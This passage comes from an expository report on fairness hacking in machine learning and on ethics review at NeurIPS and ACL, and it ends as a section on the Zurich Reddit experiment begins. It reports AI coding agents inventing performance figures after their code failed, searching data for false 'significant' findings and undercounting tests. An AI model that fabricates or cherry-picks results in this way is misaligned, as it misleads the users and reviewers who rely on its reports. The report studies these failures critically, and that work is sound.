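where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and z is 1.96 or 3.56. The printed version multiplies the two terms. With 50 people in each group and rates of 50%, the correct interval is about 20 points either side and the misprinted one about 1 point, so anyone who copied the formula would find significant bias almost everywhere. Meding and Hagendorff calculated their intervals with a standard software package, so the mistake probably affects only the printed formula.

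The correction protects against false alarms, but not against a developer who hopes to find no unfairness. Suppose the developer of this model had planned to test only race. All three gaps would count as significant, because there would be no correction for the other 133 attributes. If the developer adds those attributes, which nobody asked about, and corrects for them, two of the three gaps are no longer significant. Their corrected intervals include zero, but the interval for equal opportunity also includes a gap of 33 points, so it provides little evidence of fairness. Meding and Hagendorff recommend deciding which attributes to test before analysing the data, and this example shows how that choice can make the same model look fair or unfair.

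In the second kind of search, they kept the attribute and changed the metric. For race, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. For widowhood, 2 of 12 indicated bias against widowed people and 10 indicated bias against everyone else. These counts reflect only the direction of each gap, and some gaps may be small. Correcting for multiple tests can't show which metric to believe, because the metrics measure different things.

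In another simulation, they made the model 70 percentage points less accurate for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but three, including statistical parity, did not. Suppose, for example, that half of each group would repay a loan and that the model is right about 90% of group A and 20% of group B. In group A, it approves 90% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters, or half the group overall. In group B, it approves 20% of the repayers and 80% of the defaulters, which is also half. The approval rates are equal, so statistical parity shows no bias, even though the model is wrong about most of group B.

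Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot tell whether either side did it intentionally. Calling it fairness hacking seems too strong without any sign that either side searched for a favorable result.

### Changing only the evaluation

A fairness hacker doesn't even need a second metric. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used American census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They listed nine decisions that a developer might make along the way, such as which racial groups to drop from the training data, how to divide ages and incomes into bands, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off. Each decision had between two and five options. Every combination gave

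4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 designs.

They scored each resulting model by its equalized odds difference across racial groups, which is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. A score of 0 is perfectly fair by this metric, and 1 is as unfair as possible.

Then they kept the models and their predictions fixed and varied only the evaluation. They used two ways of grouping people by race, two ways of treating the groups missing from the training data, and seven choices of whom to test on, which makes 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

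Regrouping people can change the measured gap because pooling groups averages their rates. An evaluator can compare every racial group separately and report the largest gap between any two, or can pool everyone who isn't white and compare them with white people. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of insured white people. Of 1,000 insured people who aren't white, 900 belong to a group in which it identifies 95% and 100 to a group in which it identifies 45%. The pooled rate is 90%, so the evaluator who pools them reports no gap, while the one who compares every group separately reports a gap of 50 points.

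Dropping a subgroup from the test is more direct. If the model works worst for a small group, leaving that group out removes the worst gap from the score. In this experiment, the evaluators left out the same groups the developer had left out of training, so nobody checked how well the model worked for them.

Choosing a subset of the data changes which people the model is tested on. The options included only Los Angeles, only San Francisco, only the largest area, and only the area with the highest share of white people. The mix of people differs between these places, and a model can make different mistakes in each.

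Simson and colleagues report scores for one model whose results varied by a typical amount. It scored 0.64 on the full data with all groups compared separately. Leaving out the two smallest groups, about 0.3% of the training data, roughly halved the score, and pooling all minority groups lowered it to 0.02. With all groups kept and compared separately, the choice of subset alone moved the score between 0.38 and 1.00.

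Rates in a very small group depend heavily on chance, so the score of 0.64 shouldn't be taken as the model's real unfairness, or the 0.02 as false. If the test data contain only one insured person from a group, the model's true positive rate for that group must be either 0% or 100%. The largest gap between any two groups will often involve such a group, so some of the wide range in these experiments is probably noise. The figure of 94.51% means that an evaluator could make nearly any of these models look good or terrible, not that nearly all of them were unfair. The pooled score is still the more misleading one to publish alone, because a reader cannot tell from it whether any small group fared badly.

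Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis as a defence. Psychologists developed the method after many published results in their field failed to replicate. The researcher lists every decision that could reasonably have gone another way, runs the analysis for every combination (each called a "universe"), and reports all the results instead of one. For the typical model above, 8 of the 28 evaluations give the good score of 0.02, and all eight pool the minority groups. A reader who sees all 28 results can tell that the good score depends on this pooling.

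The method can also show which decisions matter most. In the 61,440 designs, the largest single influence was how the developer split the data for training and testing, in particular whether both parts had to contain the same proportion of insured people or of each race. This accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. Few developers would think of splitting the data as a decision about fairness. Simson and colleagues studied only one task and don't claim that the same decisions would matter elsewhere.

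The full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computing, but a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well. Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes even less computing. The weak point is the list of decisions. If a developer leaves pooled groups off the list, or lists only pooled groups, the analysis will have the same problem it was meant to expose.

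### Picking a lucky split

Developers normally split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. A different split gives a slightly different model and a different score. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) examined what happens when a developer picks a model because it looked fair on one split. They call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, and note that it can happen by accident.

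Researchers trained four common types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data. The table compares the average disparity with the disparity on the split that suited logistic regression best.

| Model type | Average over ten splits | Split that suited logistic regression best |
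| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

On average, logistic regression was about twice as unfair as the other three models. On one split it was the fairest of the four, so a developer who ran only that split could have chosen it in good faith. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since all four models were between 91% and 94% accurate on that split.

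The error comes from selecting the lowest of several noisy scores. Each score reflects both how the model usually behaves and chance differences in how the data was split, and the lowest score probably benefited from chance. That benefit doesn't carry over to new applicants. Running more splits increases the error when researchers report only the lowest score, though it makes the average more reliable.

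Black and colleagues ran the same comparison on the German Credit data, where the disparity of logistic regression fell from 9.22% on average to 0.80% on its best split. This result deserves less weight because the comparison was again between men and women, and the data are not enough to determine people's sex. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) point this out in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, although researchers commonly believe that one of the columns records sex.

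Even an average over many splits can mislead if the model will be used on people who differ from those in the test data. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them in a more rural part of the region. The disparity of logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63%. The random forest had the lowest disparity in the county, at 1.02%, but rose to 5.94% outside it, while the support vector machine rose only from 1.12% to 2.68%. A developer who knows this can choose a test area that makes a model look fairer.

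In a typical American case about unequal effects, the person alleging discrimination must show that the disparity is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. That seems right, particularly since the company can run as many tests as it likes before making the claim, while the plaintiff usually sees only the results.

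### Letting software do the searching

The earlier experiments took researchers some effort to set up, but newer work suggests that the effort is shrinking. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied a related trick with explanations. SHAP, a common method of explaining a model, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. An organisation might use the results to argue that race played little part in its decisions. But equally accurate models can give different explanations, so the organisation could keep training models until it finds one that gives the explanation it wants.

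Sharma and colleagues automated this search. They trained an ordinary model on each of 23 familiar data sets and noted its most important input. Their software then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but in which that input was not among the top three. It found one within an hour for 15 of the data sets. Fourteen of those searches took less than six minutes, and the quickest took three seconds.

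The search does not always work. Sharma and colleagues also tried to reduce the importance of 92 individual inputs, and for 20 of them they found no sufficiently accurate model within 12 hours. Success depends on how much the inputs overlap. Race can appear unimportant if the model relies instead on postcode, which may reveal much of the same information, but when no other input carries that information, reducing the importance of race also reduces accuracy. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone does this in practice. They studied explanations rather than fairness scores, but the method can optimise any number, including a fairness score.

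AI agents can now carry out a whole analysis from a written request. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents to build models that detect skin cancer. Some instructions did not mention fairness, some told the agent to be fair across skin tones, and the most detailed named a metric and suggested methods. The researchers ran each agent seven times per instruction and tested the models on separate images, balanced between light and dark skin.

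The agents' models were less accurate and less fair than the experts' models, and their results varied much more from run to run. When one agent, AIDE, received only the general request to be fair, its programs neither measured fairness nor used the skin tone data. With the detailed instructions, all seven of its programs tried to correct for skin tone, but the models were often barely better than guessing for people with the darkest skin. In some runs, a bug prevented any model from running, but the agent still wrote a report with invented performance figures.

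Richter and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and the agents ran on older language models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Current agents would probably build better models. The agents' reports are a more lasting concern, because a user without technical training could not have known that the figures were false.

Stronger agents don't necessarily search for findings more honestly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data from a job support programme that had no effect, asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", and let the agents choose the outcome, the people to include and the statistical model. A sound test would have given a significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was at the low end, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%.

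Agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, as Meding and Hagendorff recommend, but this did not solve the problem. A Bonferroni correction works if the list of tests is complete and independent of the data. The agents decided which tests to count after looking at the data, and an agent that has tried 100 analyses but lists 10 will divide the significance threshold by 10 instead of 100.

Gunsilius and colleagues devised a correction that makes use of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They take the analysis that the agent chose and run its code on many random subsamples of the data. Some subsamples give a result at least as favourable as the original p-value, and the others do not. They then give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the same instructions, and count how often the copies choose the same analysis.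 If a is the share of favourable subsamples on which they choose it and b the share of the others, then

corrected p = (p × a) / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.02, and its copies choose the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples but 10% of the others. The corrected value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or about 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the copies choose the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value does not change. In the job programme experiment, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to 5.1%. The correction cannot account for a person who keeps rewording the instructions until the agent returns something useful, because that person's choices cannot be replayed.

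Other studies are less alarming. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each ran the same study of immigration and support for social policy 20 times. Prompts biased how the agents described the results, but not the estimates themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that prompts pushing for confirmation did not reduce overall accuracy. But some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the agent was supposed to say so. On these, accuracy dropped from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex.

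Automation clearly makes the search less work, though how far an agent goes depends on the agent and the request. None of these studies asked an agent for a flattering fairness score, but such a score is usually easier to compute than the analyses in the job programme experiment, and an agent could run the 28 evaluations in *One Model Many Scores* with very little work. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that when evidence for a claim is easy to generate, researchers should put more effort into experiments that could prove the claim wrong. For fairness, that would mean looking for the groups and places in which a model does worst.

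### What published papers show

These experiments show that the same model can be made to look fair or unfair, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The closest thing to evidence on that comes from Simson, Fabris and Kern, who examined 280 experiments in 142 papers on fair machine learning. They looked at which data the papers used, how the researchers prepared it and whether a reader could reconstruct the process.

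ProPublica's COMPAS data sort people into six racial categories. Of the 69 papers that used the data, 59 gave enough detail to show how the researchers treated race. In 38 of these, they dropped some groups, in 20 they merged groups, and in one they kept all the data as it was. The researchers prepared the data in eight ways, and most ended up with just two groups. The same kinds of regrouping and exclusion greatly changed the scores in *One Model Many Scores*.

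To see whether such differences affect conclusions, Simson, Fabris and Kern used a data set from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways, with different versions of the data, protected attributes and age bands. They trained the same 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them by performance and by fairness, measured as equalized odds. The performance rankings were similar across preparations, with an average correlation of 0.747, where 1 means an identical order. The average correlation for fairness was 0.04, so a model's fairness rank under one preparation was almost no help in predicting its rank under another. In one comparison, the second-fairest model became the second least fair.

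This is good evidence that researchers could choose their results, but weak evidence that they do. Most who drop small groups probably do so because many fairness methods are simpler with two groups, or because an earlier paper did the same. Simson, Fabris and Kern suggest similar reasons and do not accuse anyone. Detecting deliberate selection would require knowing which analyses researchers ran and left out, and papers seldom give even basic details. For half of the experiments involving prediction, a reader would have to guess which inputs the model used or could not work it out at all. Code was available for only 39% of the 280 experiments.

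The papers in the main sample date from 2021 or earlier. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found mostly the same habits, except that researchers had quickly adopted newer census data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) still describes comparisons of fairness methods as relying on a narrow, inconsistently chosen range of data sets, and offers a shared collection as a remedy. A shared collection with fixed preparation would remove some of the choices, but authors could still pick the data sets on which their method does well.

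No one can therefore say what proportion of published fairness results come from hacking. The intention may not matter much to a reader of one paper, though, because a researcher who drops three groups for convenience will publish the same score as one who drops them to hide a gap.

### What authors can do and what needs an outsider

Researchers can fix much of this without anyone's permission. They can publish their code, keep small groups in the data or explain why they left them out, and give a confidence interval with each score. They can test on many splits and report the average and the range. They can also evaluate the finished model in several ways and report all the results. Black and colleagues point out that most of the tools already exist, because developers routinely make such checks for accuracy. An honest team has reason to use them too, because a lucky split could otherwise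 mislead it.

These steps do less to stop someone who wants a particular answer. Black and colleagues suggest that developers record every analysis they run before settling on a model, but only the developer knows whether the record is complete. Preregistration helps if someone else holds the plan and can show that it was written before the analysis. A multiverse analysis is more convincing if people outside the team, such as reviewers or a group the model affects, can add to the list of decisions it varies. Outside input also makes the choice of metric more convincing, since more testing cannot justify that choice.

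Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many plausible models and plot their explanations. If the authors' explanation lies far from nearly all the others, the reviewer has reason to ask how the authors arrived at it, though an unusual result does not prove hacking. A reviewer could check a fairness score in the same way. An agent's analysis is easier to examine than a person's if the authors share the exact instructions and the same version of the agent still exists.

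For lending and other regulated uses, Black and colleagues propose that the regulator test models on data the developer has never seen, much as bank regulators test how banks would survive a crisis without telling them the scenario in advance. The regulator would then do the measuring instead of the developer, which would make a lucky split much harder to exploit. Developers might still learn to pass the hidden test if they could take it repeatedly, so the regulator would have to replace the data regularly or keep several sets. It would also have to decide which groups and which metric to use.

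Journal editors are the outsiders with the most immediate power over research papers. Meding and Hagendorff note that journals often reject papers with poor statistical tests before they reach a reviewer. Journals do not do this for fairness metrics, which are also statistical tests.

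## Ethics review at the NeurIPS conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference organisers hold much of the power that journal editors hold in other fields. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the leading venues, and its organisers have tried to use that power to improve research ethics. In 2020 they required authors to write about the harm their work might do. They also began ethics review, in which people other than the authors assess a paper's ethical problems.

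### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS introduced a requirement for a broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable. The section did not count towards the page limit, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

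About 10% of papers effectively opted out of writing a statement. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous and treated 45 of them as opt-outs, so the true share could be from 7% to 11%. The differences between subjects were much larger, with a quarter of theory papers opting out compared with 2% of papers on applications.

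Ashurst and colleagues measured the statements' optimism by counting words. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any word for a limitation. They call this a crude proxy, because an author can mention a use in hospitals, probably meaning it as a benefit, without using any of the listed words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements closely, also found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any.

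In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statements, and almost half had spent less than one. More than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed that nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them.

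The statement was still a self-evaluation. Authors decided which harms to discuss and how serious those harms were, and a poor statement had few consequences for them. Ashurst and colleagues note that researchers may have an incentive to dwell on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own interests. A more innocent explanation they offer is that some authors confused the section with the "broader impact" part of a grant application, where funders often want to hear about benefits.

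### From statement to checklist

In 2021 the organisers surveyed authors and replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on responsible research. The checklist covered matters such as reproducibility and asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Omitting that discussion was not grounds for rejection. The discussion took up space in the paper, although the organisers allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements.

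Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of impact in 768 of them (32.9%). They also read 12 of the remaining papers and found no discussion that the search had missed. Because that sample is small, the search could still have missed a discussion in up to about 22% of the remaining papers. Even then, fewer than half of all accepted papers would have discussed their impact, compared with about 90% the year before.

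Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements. The instructions asked about negative effects, but 36% of the statements discussed positive ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2% described one the authors had put into practice. Authors often attributed the danger to other people, such as malicious users or people who might train the model on biased data. Many statements were thin when they were required, but most authors wrote none when they were not.

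### How a paper reached an ethics reviewer

The first ethics reviews, in 2020, covered only the 13 papers that had done well in technical review and that a reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns. According to their own report, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer account of the risks or the removal of a problematic data set. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject papers solely on ethical grounds until 2021, which seems inconsistent with those four rejections. The 2020 rule seems only to have prevented rejections based on the impact statement.

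*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) describes how the process worked after the organisers expanded it in 2021. Any technical reviewer, whose job is to judge whether the science is sound, could flag a paper for ethics review by ticking a box on the review form, and could specify what kind of expertise it needed. The area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, could also flag it. Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. With few exceptions, the other papers received no ethics review.

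An algorithm then assigned each flagged paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, who had four or five papers each. The organisers had recruited many of them from outside machine learning. Their expertise did not closely match the demand. Of the 105, 92 knew about discrimination and fairness, a concern in 34 flagged papers, while only 13 had legal expertise, which reviewers requested for 28.

The ethics reviewers joined the discussion of the paper, and the authors could reply to them. By then the authors had seen their technical reviews and scores. The area chair weighed both the technical and the ethics reviews. The ethics review chairs and the programme chairs, who run the whole selection, decided together what to do about serious cases.

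In most cases, the ethics reviewers only asked for a fuller discussion of some risk, though they sometimes wanted new experiments, a different data set or limits on releasing the code. The chairs made acceptance of eight papers conditional on certain changes, and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have fixed the problems before the deadline for final versions. Another paper was rejected, partly on ethical grounds, in a separate track for data sets and benchmarks, which the organisers had at first left out of ethics review.

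### How often reviewers agreed

The process depends on reviewers flagging papers, so it matters whether different reviewers would flag the same ones. The organisers could test this because they had sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent reviewing was. The first committees flagged 23 of these papers and the second committees flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

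If both sets of committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

(23 × 22) / 882 = 0.57 papers.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would both have flagged three or more of the same papers only about 2% of the time, so the flags reflected something about the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

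Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for chance. It is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers (95.6%), and almost all of those 843 were papers that neither had flagged. Two committees that flagged papers this rarely would agree on 95.0% by chance, so kappa is only 0.11 (calculated from unrounded values).

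The ethics reviewers agreed more often. In 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer said there was no ethical issue, and in 42% of those the other reviewer disagreed, so the two split on about 26% of the papers (0.61 × 0.42). Both saw an issue in 39% and neither did in 35%. They therefore agreed on 74% of papers, against about 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49.

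The comparison is rough, because kappa tends to be low when the thing being judged is rare, and the ethics reviewers saw only papers that somebody had already flagged. Still, it suggests flagging was less reliable than the ethics review. The ethics reviewers disagreed more about whether the authors had dealt with a problem. In about 35% of the papers (43% of 82%), one reviewer thought the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue and the other thought they hadn't.

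Reviewers flagged some papers by mistake, either because the results were poorly presented or because they suspected plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. Papers that reviewers should have flagged but did not are harder to count. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as others that used data sets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

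NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. This is weak evidence that ethics affected the decisions, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons.

### Whether the process educated anyone

Bengio and colleagues describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They wanted to prompt reflection, so, unlike in 2020, they arranged ethics reviews even for papers with no chance of acceptance. Given that aim, the process should be judged by what authors learned, and a single rejection does not mean it failed.

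There is a little evidence that authors learned from the ethics reviews. They replied to 140 of the 452 reviews, or 31%, and some improved their papers significantly. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the organisers checked whether authors had followed the advice only for the eight papers whose acceptance depended on it. Other researchers had limited opportunity to learn from the reviews. Liu and colleagues could obtain the reviews of only 50 papers, because those of another 215, all rejected, were not public. No one seems to have measured whether authors planned their next project differently.

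The ethics reviewers supplied expertise that many authors lack, but they examined only the papers that technical reviewers chose, and the technical reviewers' training is mostly the same as the authors'. The guidelines that NeurIPS (2024) issued three years later told ethics reviewers to assess specifically the risks that the technical reviewers had flagged, which gives an outsider even less opportunity to notice something new.

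The review also comes after the research is finished. The ethics chairs of NAACL (2021), a conference on computational linguistics, observed that researchers who violated people's privacy when collecting data cannot put that right in the paper. An institutional review board, which approves studies of human subjects before they begin, can prevent such harm, though its scope is narrower.

Reviewers also depend on the authors' account of what they did. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports interviews with researchers in a field whose conferences have similar reviews. One researcher doubted that a reviewer could ever determine whether research was ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up". Ethics reviewers therefore have difficulty catching fairness hacking.

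### Growth, and the rules in 2026

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | not given | not given | 641 |

The figures for 2021 and 2025 exclude submissions to the data sets track. The others come from NeurIPS (2023) and a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024). The 2022 count of 474 flagged papers is uncertain, since *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, by that year's ethics chairs (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), reported 500. It also reported that 103 of the 419 flagged papers it counted in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. The form gave reviewers no space to explain a flag.

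The 2023 chairs interpreted the drop in the share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but a change to the review form is at least as likely an explanation. In 2022, main-track reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and they did so for 80 papers. In 2023 they had to name one. Excluding those 80 papers lowers the main track's 2022 rate from 3.5% to 2.7%, so the 2023 rate of 3.2% would be an increase. Fairness concerns rose from 47 main-track papers in 2022 to 122 in 2023, though the new form may explain part of that increase too.

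The number of ethics reviewers has so far kept up with the number of flagged papers. Both increased about 3.6-fold between 2021 and 2024. In 2025, the conference had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers, according to NeurIPS (2025).

Under the current rules, ethics reviewers act as advisers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) leaves all decisions to the main programme committee and describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's Code of Ethics, but expects to do so only rarely. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

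Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. In 2026, the technical review period ended on 25 June. Ethics review followed, as in 2021, with a main period from 6 to 20 July and an emergency period until 13 August. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. Authors receive the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names and, if their paper is accepted, decide whether to publish the reviews.

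Ethics review at NeurIPS is a partial form of external accountability. Since 2023 the standard has been a written code that authors do not choose. Reviewers outside the project assess the paper, and the programme committee can refuse to publish it. But most of these reviewers work in the same field as the authors and will submit papers of their own. The two ethics review chairs for 2026 work at Microsoft and Intel, which have a commercial interest in machine learning. These ties are not evidence of bias, but they make the review less independent of the profession than of the project. Confidentiality protects authors from public suspicion when a paper is flagged by mistake, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the committee used the reviewers' advice.

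### How computational linguistics does it

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study how computers process language, have run similar reviews. At the 2021 conference of its North American chapter, NAACL, reviewers flagged 8% of main-track papers, a much higher share than at NeurIPS that year. The ethics chairs screened the flags first. If a reviewer had given no reason, they asked for one or had the reviewer remove the flag. Of 156 flagged papers across three tracks, 113 went to an ethics committee of 38 people from 22 countries.

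No committee member reviewed a paper from their own country. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a later guide from ACL, explains that reviewers may come under pressure from their institutions or governments. After the reviews, 30 papers still had a good chance of acceptance. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting 4. The chairs of each track made the final decisions.

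More recent figures show how much work the screening saves. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers for that year's main ACL conference. The chairs thought only 75 of them needed a full ethics review. The reviewers found major issues in 27 papers and recommended rejecting another four.

Ethics reviewers' advice can also have little force. ACL authors first submit a paper to a shared reviewing service, then decide whether to submit it to a particular conference. Seven of the papers with major issues went on to ACL, which rejected four and accepted three after hearing from the authors and senior area chairs. Ethics reviewers had recommended rejecting four papers, one of which went on to the conference and was rejected.

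### Objections and proposals

Critics can fairly complain that it is unjust to question one paper and ignore another with the same problem, and the figures from 2021 support them. Bengio and colleagues reply that nobody should expect perfect agreement, and they recommend better guidance and automatic searches for common problems. Their reply is reasonable as long as a flag brings only advice. It would be much weaker if flags often led to rejection, because acceptance would then depend on which reviewers a paper got. Conferences would need to make flagging more reliable before giving ethics reviewers more power.

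Some of the disagreement may come from the different meanings of "ethics". *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the integrity of the findings, harm done during the research, and the later consequences of using the research. Faked results, underpaid data workers and a method that helps a government track dissidents would fall under different headings and need different experts. One tick box covers them all, so two reviewers can disagree about a paper because they are looking for different things.

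Ethics review also takes time. Bengio and colleagues found that ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper because the checklist didn't tell them enough. In 2023 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave priority to papers with an average technical score above 4.5 out of 10. This directs reviewers' effort to papers the conference might publish, but weaker papers get no ethics advice. Computational linguistics has a worse shortage of reviewing capacity. In 2026 the editors of ACL Rolling Review, the field's shared reviewing service, wrote in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* that there were at times too many sound papers for the system to handle. The Association for Computational Linguistics is considering limits on submissions for the first time in its history.

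The most fundamental objection to ethics review is that it lets a committee police ideas. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that some researchers fear restrictions on open inquiry, and that others doubt whether anyone can predict the consequences of research. Laws and customs also vary. Luccioni and colleagues did not require approval from an institutional review board, because access to one differs so much between countries. ACL's guide gives the example of an ethics reviewer who faults authors for paying their workers less than the British minimum wage, and says that reviewers should ask about a local living wage instead.

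In 2021, the NeurIPS main track rejected one paper out of 9,122 on ethical grounds, and its authors could still publish it elsewhere. This gives little support to the fear of censorship and suggests that the process is more likely to be too weak than too strict. However, a reviewer's disapproval can discourage unpopular research without a formal rejection, and a count of rejections would not show this.

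Other conferences have adopted much the same arrangement. The review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional ethics flag and a list of expertise like the one at NeurIPS. Ethics review at security conferences has had similar problems. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) lists heavy workloads, inconsistent procedures and the risk of overregulation among them, and quotes a senior researcher's complaint that every new chair wants to try a few experiments.

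Srikumar and colleagues also want conferences and journals to experiment with ethics review, but in a coordinated way. They propose that these venues state what their reviews are for, try different designs, study the effects on researchers and share the results. They would also involve social scientists, lawyers and people whom the technology may harm. Coordination would let organisers learn from one another's mistakes, though it would not by itself stop authors from taking a rejected paper to a more lenient venue.

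NeurIPS could make a modest start by publishing comparable figures. ACL's guide asks ethics chairs to record how many papers reviewers flagged, how many received an ethics review, and how many the conference accepted conditionally or rejected on ethical grounds. NeurIPS published all of these for 2021, but its 2025 fact sheet gives only the number of ethics reviewers.

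## The Zurich Reddit experiment and the limits of human-subjects review

Unlike the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, an institutional review board (IRB) can stop a study before it begins. American universities and hospitals have had such boards for about half a century, and many other countries have similar research ethics committees. In 2024 a committee at the University of Zurich considered a plan for AI programs to argue with unsuspecting people on Reddit. The committee recommended changes but could not require them, and the researchers went ahead without making the most important ones.

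### Where review boards came from

The scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study did much to shape the American rules. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1969 the government asked a panel of medical experts whether to end the study, and the panel recommended continuing. The study ended only in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, told a journalist about it.

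Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required review boards at institutions receiving certain federal research money. The law also created a commission to work out ethical principles, and the commission's Belmont Report (1979) set out three. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means minimizing harm and weighing it against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which the Tuskegee doctors had not done.

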